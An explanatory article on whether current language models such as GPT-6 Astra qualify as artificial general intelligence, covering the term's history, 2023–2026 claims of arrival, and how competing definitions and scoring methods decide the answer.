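# Are Current Language Models Already Artificial General Intelligence? Definitions, Long Tasks and the Use of the Term

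## What is being claimed, and where the term came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with broad, roughly human-level cognitive ability. People disagree about how broad the ability must be and which humans it should be compared with. For most of the term's history, everyone agreed that no such machine existed. Since 2023, some researchers and executives have said that the language models behind products such as ChatGPT are AGI. Critics reply that these models do well on many short tasks but still fail too often at long, open-ended work to deserve the name. Others think the term is no longer useful, whatever the machines can do.

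### The systems in question

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers rather than hand-written rules. Developers train it to predict text and then train it further to answer, reason and act. Most models now take images as well. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the number of tokens a model can take into account at one time is its context window. The San Francisco company OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model at the centre of the present dispute, on 3 September 2026. According to ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*, its context window is about 1.05 million tokens. That is enough for several ordinary novels. A model cannot use anything outside its window unless something brings it back in.

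Bringing it back is one job of the harness, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions and manages its context. A simple harness gives the model a file for notes. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that two years earlier people in his field would have asked for ever longer contexts, but that a scratchpad with shorter ones turned out to go "unreasonably far". The harness can also affect test scores. The Indian newspaper Business Standard reports that on one set of unfamiliar puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% under a standard harness and 99.9% under one that let it keep its own reasoning from move to move.

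An agent is a language model that software called a harness runs in a loop, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. The model chooses an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. A chatbot can explain how to book a tennis court, but an agent can open the website and book it. Booking a court is one of the errands in OpenAI's launch video for Astra, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026).

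To compare such systems, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Like a driving test, a benchmark gives only indirect evidence of how the test-taker will perform outside the test. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes this point about machines. A person who does well in the bar exam can usually do many other things that the exam leaves out, but a machine with the same mark may not be able to.

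The adjectives "long-horizon" and "jagged" come up constantly. A long-horizon task has many dependent steps and would take a skilled person hours, days or longer. Moving house is a long-horizon task, unlike adding up a restaurant bill, because the van, the keys, the electricity contract and the school places depend on one another, and a wrong date in the first week can disrupt the sixth. A system has jagged abilities if it is better than experts in some areas and worse than ordinary people in others, like a colleague who translates a contract into five languages before lunch and by three o'clock has forgotten what the client asked for that morning. People's abilities are uneven too, but experience with people gives a fair idea of which strengths go together, and that experience is a poor guide to machines.

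### Where the term came from

Two parties coined the term independently. In 1997 the physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in an article on automated military industry and the dangers of new technology, but hardly anyone noticed. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) traces the second coinage to 2001, when a group of researchers planning a book could not agree on a title. "Artificial intelligence" had been the name of the field since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, whose organisers wanted machines with the whole range of human intelligence, but by 2000 the phrase covered chess programs and spam filters. The group tried "real AI" and "synthetic intelligence" and liked neither. Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree and would later co-found DeepMind, then proposed on the mailing list that they add "general" to the name, since their subject was machines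 with general abilities.

Ben Goertzel, one of the book's editors, and his colleagues settled on the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2002. The book came out some years later, and a series of workshops under the same name began in 2006. Around 2005, Gubrud, a stranger to the community, said in one of its online discussions that he had used the term in 1997. Others in the community checked and confirmed that he had.

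The word "general" marked a contrast with narrow AI, meaning systems that master a single task. The standard example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess. Mitchell describes the new term as an attempt to bring the field back to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, told Scientific American that it was "a pejorative" that divided the field into people doing the real work and people wasting their time, although much of the supposedly wasted work on games later helped the whole field. Both accounts can be accurate, because a name that sets one's own work apart from "narrow" work describes a research programme and also belittles other researchers' work.

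Mitchell notes that when robots kept failing at doorknobs and laundry, people quietly dropped the physical world from the common definitions, and AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. That made AGI easier to achieve. Later the standard rose again, because many people began to hear "AGI" as "smarter than any human". In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, objects that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. He thinks the first large language models were already general, even though they were barely articulate.

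### Claims of arrival since 2023

The main public claims run as follows.

- 2023: Researchers at Microsoft reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, at that time OpenAI's new model. The word claims a beginning and stops short of arrival.
- 2023: Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford University published an essay which held that AGI was already here. Their ground was that language models could do things for which nobody had directly trained them.
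- February 2026: A comment in the journal *Nature* argued that current language models already have general intelligence at the human level.
- March 2026: Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said on Lex Fridman's podcast, "I think we've achieved AGI." He then seemed to retreat slightly, as Field (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'I think we've achieved AGI'*, noted at the time.
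- 3 September 2026: Brockman closed the press briefing on Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era."
- 6 September 2026: Huang wrote on the social network X that "AGI has arrived", this time about Astra.
- September 2026: The consultancy Forrester agreed that it had arrived, with the reservation in the title of Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.
- November 2026: Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX, went a step further and announced that superintelligence had arrived.

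These people made different claims. The 2023 essay concerned models that almost nobody would now call impressive, and it based its claim on their breadth alone. Huang's statement in March answered a definition that Fridman had put to him, an AI able to build and run a technology company worth a billion dollars. According to the summary in Intelligibberish's *AI News* (2026), Huang did not require the company to last, so an AI that built a viral app, earned a billion dollars and then shut down would still qualify. His standard requires high earnings but little endurance, the quality that most critics of the AGI claim care about.

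### What Brockman claimed

Brockman's closing line was widely repeated without the rest of the briefing, which was more careful. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to a report by Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack, quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." Asked directly whether OpenAI had reached AGI, he said that for him personally it had. Fried adds that Brockman left it to users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

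He also gave a reason, which most reports left out. He said the same models were solving mathematical problems that had been open for a century and were useful in the economy and in people's private lives. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* has the fullest wording. His argument is based on the models' breadth and peak performance, and doesn't cover how reliably they work or for how long without help.

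A reporter then asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman did not say yes. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The Swiss newspaper Blick, in *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, reports that he also said AGI is not a sharp threshold that can be measured mathematically, and comments drily that nobody can refute a feeling. The comment is fair as to the formal question, though Brockman did commit himself on the personal question.

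The claim was Brockman's own opinion, but he gave it as president of the company at its launch event. Some reports attributed it to the company. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, writes that OpenAI says the model likely marks the onset of AGI. But OpenAI's official account did not use the term in its launch posts, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), and Business Standard found no formal claim in the launch materials.

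OpenAI's leaders did not agree either. In late August Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that the company was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI before the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there. Huxiu counted three answers from three executives within ten days. Days before the launch, Altman also told a podcast that AGI was "at best" a very poorly defined term and that he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term.

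In the Stratechery interview, which took place before the launch, Brockman was even less definite about the date. He said that "in some ways" the AGI era had begun, and that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the next one. He said OpenAI's founders had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but it had not happened that way. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) mistakenly cites this interview as the source of Brockman's sentence "For me personally, I do think we're there." The sentence is not in the published transcript, and ynet reports that he said it in the press briefing.

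### What Huang claimed

Huang's post of 6 September had none of these hedges. He was congratulating OpenAI in reply to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built the data centre there. Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, as The Next Web points out, and both Nvidia and Crusoe gain if lenders and investors believe the claim. That doesn't make the claim false. The bigger problem is that Huang gave no definition of AGI, so the claim can't be checked. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

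On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI published an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. Pachocki took the models' power seriously, perhaps more so than Huang did, and did not rely on the term AGI to make his case.

### Since October 2026

Neither Brockman nor Huang seems to have withdrawn his statement by early December 2026, but the discussion has moved on to superintelligence. In November a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Mathematicians were still checking the proof on 23 November, according to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026). Musk responded to the announcement with his claim of superintelligence, but *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*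 (El Cronista, 2026) notes that he named no model that had reached that level. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, argued that intelligence no longer held the models back and that what remained was "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

At an Amazon event on 1 December, Altman promised that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing known to humanity. Business Standard's account, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), contains no declaration of AGI.

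### Three questions in one dispute

People who argue about whether AGI has arrived are usually arguing about what the term means, what the systems can do, and whether the term is worth using. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others.

Goertzel, who has used Astra, says in Musser's article that it gets his work done faster but does nothing he could not do himself and lacks a creative spark. Agüera y Arcas, who also speaks in the article, could accept all of this and still hold that AGI arrived years ago, because he considers a system general once it has mastered language. More tests of Astra would not settle their disagreement, because it is about what the term means. Forrester and Marcus also disagree partly about the definition. Forrester complains that Marcus helped write one definition and then shifted to a list of ten requirements, several of which would be better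 evidence of superintelligence.

Researchers can measure what the systems can do, at least in principle. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, answered Musk that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. The fact about cars can be checked, but whether it counts against the claim depends on whether the definition of AGI includes the physical world, and many current definitions leave it out.

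The psychologist Alison Gopnik considers AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan", because she thinks that general intelligence does not exist in people or machines. Altman has been nearly as dismissive of the term, yet he expects more from the technology than almost anyone, so a low opinion of the term is not evidence of a low opinion of the technology. Brockman was also commenting on the term when he called AGI a "spiritual concept". The reporter had asked whether OpenAI had achieved it, and he answered by describing the purpose the term serves for the company.

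Musser observes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. The same test result can therefore support either answer to whether current models are AGI, and a reader who looks at the scores before settling on a definition will be tempted to choose one that fits the scores.

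## Choosing a definition

Defining AGI requires at least six choices: which tasks count, which humans the machine has to match, how well it must perform, how much it must do unaided, whether it must learn on the job, and whether the cost of the work matters. Most published definitions specify only two or three of these, so two people can accept the same definition and still disagree about whether a particular machine meets it.

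### Tasks, success, autonomy, learning and cost

The goal once included physical work, which the common definitions later dropped. Scientific American recounts that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". The "coffee test", often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Companies now differ in how many tasks they require. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes Google's definition, "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", and Microsoft's, which requires human performance "at all tasks". A machine could fail at many tasks that people can do and still meet Google's standard, but failing at just one would rule it out under Microsoft's.

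A definition also needs to specify how well a system must perform. In "Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and found that some set no such standard. They raised this objection to the 2023 essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, arguing that a model that can write code but doesn't reliably get it right has broad abilities but does not yet perform well enough. Marcus's 2022 definition did require "resourcefulness and reliability" comparable to a person's.

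Autonomy is separate from skill. If a model drafts a good contract while a lawyer checks every clause, the quality of the contract may depend on the lawyer's judgement. Only a test without the lawyer can show whether the model can do the work alone.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote in 2015 that an AGI "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". A machine that knew a great deal at release but learned nothing afterwards would not qualify. François Chollet goes further by measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Morris and colleagues also require the ability to learn, but do not say whether the learning must last beyond a single conversation.

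Few definitions consider the resources a system uses. Pei Wang's does, describing intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources" (quoted in Fletcher and Khan). On that view, a machine that finds the right answer by trying a billion candidates has shown little intelligence.

### Which humans

"Human level" can refer to the best person at each task, a person picked at random, the average across all people, or a group as large as humanity. Fletcher and Khan find that the company definitions fit several of these readings. One definition, which scores ten domains of ability, uses a well-educated adult as its standard.

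Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that beating a randomly selected person isn't very interesting, because employers hire specialists instead. Suppose, for illustration, that one adult in fifty can translate a legal contract from Portuguese. The median translator is then better at it than 99% of all adults. A machine could beat 98.5% of adults and still be worse than three out of four translators.

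Todd's argument is sound if the question is whom the machine could replace, but weaker if the question is whether it has the kind of intelligence that people have. A randomly chosen adult can't translate the contract, set a broken bone or audit a bank, and nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence. The right comparison depends on what the verdict is for, and a claim of "human level" is incomplete unless it specifies which humans, because that choice usually decides the answer.

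### Universal intelligence: a measure without humans

Shane Legg, who had proposed the word "general" for the field's name, later tried to define intelligence without reference to people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from a sentence that they distilled from psychologists' definitions: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turn each part of it into mathematics:

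$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent. It can be a program or a person pressing keys. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment: a game, a puzzle or anything else that answers the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
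- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the value, the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, a capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of their environments is a game with two coins. Someone tosses them, the player guesses the number of heads, and a right guess wins the coins. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess. The agent's score in this game goes into the sum, along with its scores in every other computable game.

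The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of description, so an environment that takes 30 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, if an intelligence test shows 2, 4, 6, 8, the correct answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

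The formula ranks narrow machines near the bottom. Deep Blue scores highly in chess, but chess is just one environment with a small weight, and the computer scores poorly everywhere else. A basic program that records which actions have worked would rank above Deep Blue, because that program can exploit simple patterns in almost every environment.

No computer can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because none can calculate $K$ in general. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running after a year, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a running program will ever stop. The shortest known description therefore gives only an upper limit on $K$. Legg and Hutter propose getting around this by generating programs at random, testing the agent in the environments they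 describe, and weighting each result by the program's length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), a later attempt at something similar, calls the original "only a theoretical definition".

Two objections would remain even with a perfect approximation. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and Legg and Hutter concede that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) adds that the weighting favours the simplest problems very heavily and that complexity is a poor measure of difficulty.

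The bigger problem in a dispute about AGI is that Legg and Hutter's scale doesn't set a score that counts as AGI. They do not know where a human would fall on it and suspect that it might not be very high, since the brain is specialised for the information human senses provide. The scale also ignores how much computation an agent needs, so the top score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment before each move and that nobody could ever run.

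### "Levels of AGI": performance against generality

Legg is also a co-author of "Levels of AGI", which again compares systems with people. The paper's grid has two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance. The grid classes this range as either narrow, meaning a clearly limited task or set of tasks, or general, meaning a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. Morris and colleagues filled in the grid's examples in September 2023.

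| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
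| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be superintelligence) |

A system's general rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so excelling at a few does not raise it. The language models of 2023 were "competent" at short essays and simple code, but their overall rating was "emerging" because that was their level on most other tasks, such as mathematics and getting facts right.

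Most of the present dispute is over the line between "emerging" and "competent". Crossing it is a bigger step than the table suggests, because the comparison group changes along with the standard. An "emerging" system is compared with unskilled people, while a "competent" one is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, which for writing in English means people who are literate and fluent in English. Even specialists blur this distinction. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as roughly median human level on most cognitive tasks and equates that with "Competent AGI", but the median human and the median skilled human are very different people, as the translators show.

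The paper leaves the pass mark open. It requires a competent system to reach the median on "most" cognitive tasks, but when Morris and colleagues discuss what share of a future benchmark a system should pass, they expect "a very high percentage", probably short of 100. A machine that reached the median on 60% of tasks would meet only the first standard. They also propose no benchmark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a sequel to Google DeepMind's framework, finds that existing tests still do not cover all of human cognition or include robust comparisons with people. Such comparisons are necessary because researchers cannot tell whether a machine matches the median accountant, for example, without testing accountants too.

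Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the DeepMind grid's other axis, generality, on which a system either is general or isn't. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) replaces this with five degrees of generality, the fourth of which requires success across the majority of human cognitive domains. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, contrasts the DeepMind grid, which sets minimum performance, with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, which measures the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered.

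"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy on a separate scale, from a human doing everything to an AI acting as a fully independent agent. Autonomy doesn't affect a system's AGI rating, so a competent system remains competent even if its owner limits how independently it can act. The ability to do a job is enough, even if the system isn't in use or the law forbids a machine to do that job.

### The OpenAI charter

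The definition with the most institutional weight is a clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

By most people's standards, a new employee who reports to a manager every Friday works autonomously, and a program that stops every ten minutes to ask for permission does not. The charter doesn't specify where between them a system becomes "highly autonomous." It does require autonomy, though, so a system that does excellent work under close supervision isn't AGI in this sense, however highly it ranks in DeepMind's grid.

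"Most" in "most economically valuable work" could mean most occupations, most hours or most pay. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a more specific threshold for what he prefers to call "transformative AI". An agent must pass his Economic Turing Test for half of all jobs, weighted by money, and it passes for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is a machine. The charter has no such rule. It also doesn't exclude physical work. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI meant to exclude it, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021, but the charter's wording covers the paid work of cooks, nurses and electricians. If physical work made up 40% of the total, a machine without a body would have to outperform humans at five-sixths of everything else to reach half. If only paid work counts, the definition also leaves out activities that take intelligence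 but are unpaid, such as raising one's own children or writing poems for friends.

The charter also requires AGI to "outperform" humans, whereas most definitions require it only to match them. Morris and colleagues place the charter's threshold at "Exceptional AGI", two levels above "Competent". The charter uses the plural "systems", so several specialised models might qualify together even if none would alone.

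OpenAI has not kept to one definition of AGI. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor work. In 2024 the company gave its staff a five-step scale from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation, and Fortune (2024) pointed out that none of the steps was called AGI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats that the company's mission is to make AGI benefit everyone but doesn't define the term.

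### Running GPT-6 Astra through the definitions

GPT-6 Astra is a convenient test case because informed people disagree about whether it is AGI. The table applies each definition as written.

| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | The choice that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: breadth of ability | Yes | No required level of skill |
| "Levels of AGI", Emerging | Yes | Comparison with unskilled people |
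| "Levels of AGI", Competent | Cannot tell | Comparison with skilled people, most of whom nobody has tested |
| Shanahan: can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human | Cannot tell | Whether learning must last |
| Legg and Hutter: universal intelligence | Cannot tell | No computable score and no pass mark |
| OpenAI: "generally smarter than humans" | Cannot tell | No measure of "smarter" |
| OpenAI charter | No | "Highly autonomous" |
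| Coffee test | No | Physical tasks count |

Current models easily qualify as "Emerging AGI", because ChatGPT already had that rating in 2023. The published scores are mixed evidence for "Competent". The AGI Society, which is associated with the AGI conference series and its journal, lists OpenAI's figures: 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. None of these scores is a percentile of skilled adults, so 41.4% could be far below the median professional or above it.

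Astra fails the charter's definition even on evidence from Forrester, whose favourable verdict is based on learning, collaboration and toolmaking. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, Forrester's analysts concede that the learning they saw stays within one session and that collaboration is still unreliable, and their classification assumes close supervision. A system that needs close supervision is not highly autonomous, as the charter requires. The published scores can't show whether Astra outperforms people at most paid work. The limit on learning also explains the verdict under Shanahan's definition, because Astra picks up new tasks and his definition doesn't specify how long it must retain them.

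The AGI Society's comparison of 10 September 2026 provides a check on these results because it starts from tests rather than definitions. The society compared Astra against proposed tests ranging from Turing's imitation game to robot laboratories and driverless cars. For many of them, it had no evidence about Astra. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot account for, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. According to Diario TI, the society concluded that the published evidence is not yet enough to say that Astra has reached AGI. This agrees with the "cannot tell" column above, since the evidence falls short because tests are missing, not because Astra failed them.

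The AGI Society also guards against crediting Astra with other systems' work. OpenAI's proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a stronger internal model, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The proof therefore can't count as evidence that Astra is AGI, though it might count as evidence that OpenAI has AGI, since the charter refers to "systems" in the plural.

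The comparison also has a weakness, because a list of every proposed test amounts to a very demanding definition that no single proposer intended. The AGI Society doesn't say how many of the tests a system would have to pass. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age that the G in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test".

### How the choice goes wrong

The most common mistake is to change definitions in the middle of an argument. For example, someone might argue that Astra is above human level because it solves mathematical problems that almost nobody can solve, that AGI means human level, and that Astra can therefore do most of the world's paid work, since that is how the charter defines AGI. The first step compares Astra with ordinary people on one subject, but the conclusion compares it with professionals on nearly all subjects. Fletcher and Khan report a milder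 case from Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who has suggested that some current models have reached a kind of AGI, noting that Claude codes about as well as the company's top engineers. That compares Claude with the best humans, but on a single skill.

A switch between definitions is hard to notice when both use the same word. DeepMind defines "Competent" by a percentile of skilled adults, but none of the three criteria that Forrester used for "competent" is such a percentile. Dates can also reveal a switch. For example, Huang's announcements of March and September 2026 can't both mark the arrival of AGI unless he meant something different by the term the second time.

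Another mistake is to call a standard human level when no individual human meets it, as with "Competent AGI". Nobody is a median translator, accountant and radiologist at once, let alone median at most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that individual people also have uneven abilities but are still generally intelligent. A composite standard is good for asking what a machine could do to the labour market, which is itself a composite, but bad for denying that a machine has general intelligence, because it would deny the same of everyone. A simple precaution is to check whether an ordinary adult meets a definition before applying it to a machine.

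People can also change their definition of AGI after seeing what a model can do. Forrester's complaint that Marcus switched standards is partly fair, but the ten tasks Marcus now cites, from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, predate Astra, so he did not invent them to exclude it. People who say current models are AGI change their definitions too. Anyone who accepted the charter's definition in 2018 and now calls Astra AGI because it is broad and impressive has dropped two conditions, autonomy and outperforming humans at most work.

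Some changes to the definition of AGI are justified. Researchers stopped treating the imitation game as sufficient partly because it turned out to show how easily people are fooled, which is a defect in the test no matter who passes it. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzle benchmark that Astra nearly completed, denies that a perfect score proves AGI. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the foundation says it made this clear when it launched the benchmark, before there were any scores.

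Legg and Hutter use randomness to explain why tests and definitions should be kept separate. A random sequence is one without any pattern, and statisticians check for randomness with a battery of tests. If passing those tests were the definition, someone could construct a sequence with a hidden pattern that passed them all, and it would count as random. The sensible response is to write a better test and keep the meaning of "random" the same. Similarly, a critic may respond to a high score with a harder test of the same ability, but a critic who requires a different ability has changed the definition and should say so.

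## Scoring breadth: one number or a profile

Anyone who claims that a machine has broad ability needs a list of abilities, a test for each, and a rule for combining the results. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) supply all three in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they score a system's progress towards that standard as a percentage.

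### Ten domains worth ten points each

The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of test results by grouping tests whose scores rose and fell together. The theory puts general ability at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major IQ tests follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the broad abilities into ten domains, give each domain ten points, and divide those points among narrower tasks. People grade a model by hand, using the best tests they can find, so two graders may reach somewhat different totals.

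| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
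| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked entirely in this assessment. The scores for storage, retrieval and speed did not change. Both models scored zero for storage, which means that neither could reliably keep what it learned one day for use on another.

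These scores are out of date. On 19 August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still gave totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-6 Astra and the other models of 2026 have no score from them. Astra's successes in mathematics don't show that it would score higher than GPT-5, which already had all ten points in that domain. A model can earn those points by doing algebra, geometry and calculus well, and solving research problems adds nothing to the score. Full marks in every domain would still be a high standard for a person, because they require a mastery of all the domains that a typical graduate doesn't have.

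Models can partly compensate for a zero in one ability by using a strength in another, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". For example, developers put a whole codebase into a long context window to use working memory in place of long-term memory, or connect a model to a search engine because it cannot reliably recall facts. Long contexts are expensive, however, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that they do not scale to tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated information. Search retrieves facts but does not give the model a record of its own experience. Calling these workarounds contortions implies that an ability should lie inside the model, but few people would call a forgetful person's competence an illusion because she relies on a notebook.

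### What the averaging rule does

The total is an arithmetic mean, the sum of the ten domain scores divided by ten. A geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, which gives low scores more influence on the result. A harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the scores' reciprocals and gives low scores even more influence. Three imaginary machines show how much the choice of mean matters.

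| Machine | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in all ten domains | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% in nine, 0% in one | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% in nine, 1% in one | 90% | 63% | 9% |

These machines all have the same arithmetic mean. Their geometric means differ, but the geometric mean jumps from 0 to 63% when the score in the weakest domain rises from 0 to 1%, a change hardly anyone would notice in use.

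Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing one rule by averaging over a whole family of them:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, $n$ is the number of domains, and $p$ determines how much a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when $p$ is 1 and the harmonic mean when $p$ is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0. Fourati plots the result for $p$ from −1 to 1 and uses the curve's average height as the score. On this measure, GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. Fourati puts GPT-5's arithmetic mean at 58%, one point above the total in the table.

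GPT-5's curve falls from 58% at the arithmetic mean to 16% at the geometric mean and almost zero beyond it. GPT-5's zero in memory storage would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. A floor a thousand times smaller would halve the 16%, and a floor of 1% would raise it to about 40%, without any change in GPT-5. The overall 24% is less sensitive to the floor because it averages over the whole curve. By the same method, the machine with nine perfect domains and one zero would score about 38%.

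Fourati points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, which were 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is weak support because the two percentages measure different things, and another benchmark could have matched 58% just as well. His stronger argument for the principle is that abilities depend on one another and a complete failure in one can limit the rest, but this doesn't hold for every domain. A lawyer who has been blind from birth would score zero on much of the visual domain, and under a strict geometric mean a zero there would make her total score zero, though nobody doubts that she has general intelligence. Letting a zero in one domain reduce the total to zero is reasonable only if the work in question can't be done without that domain.

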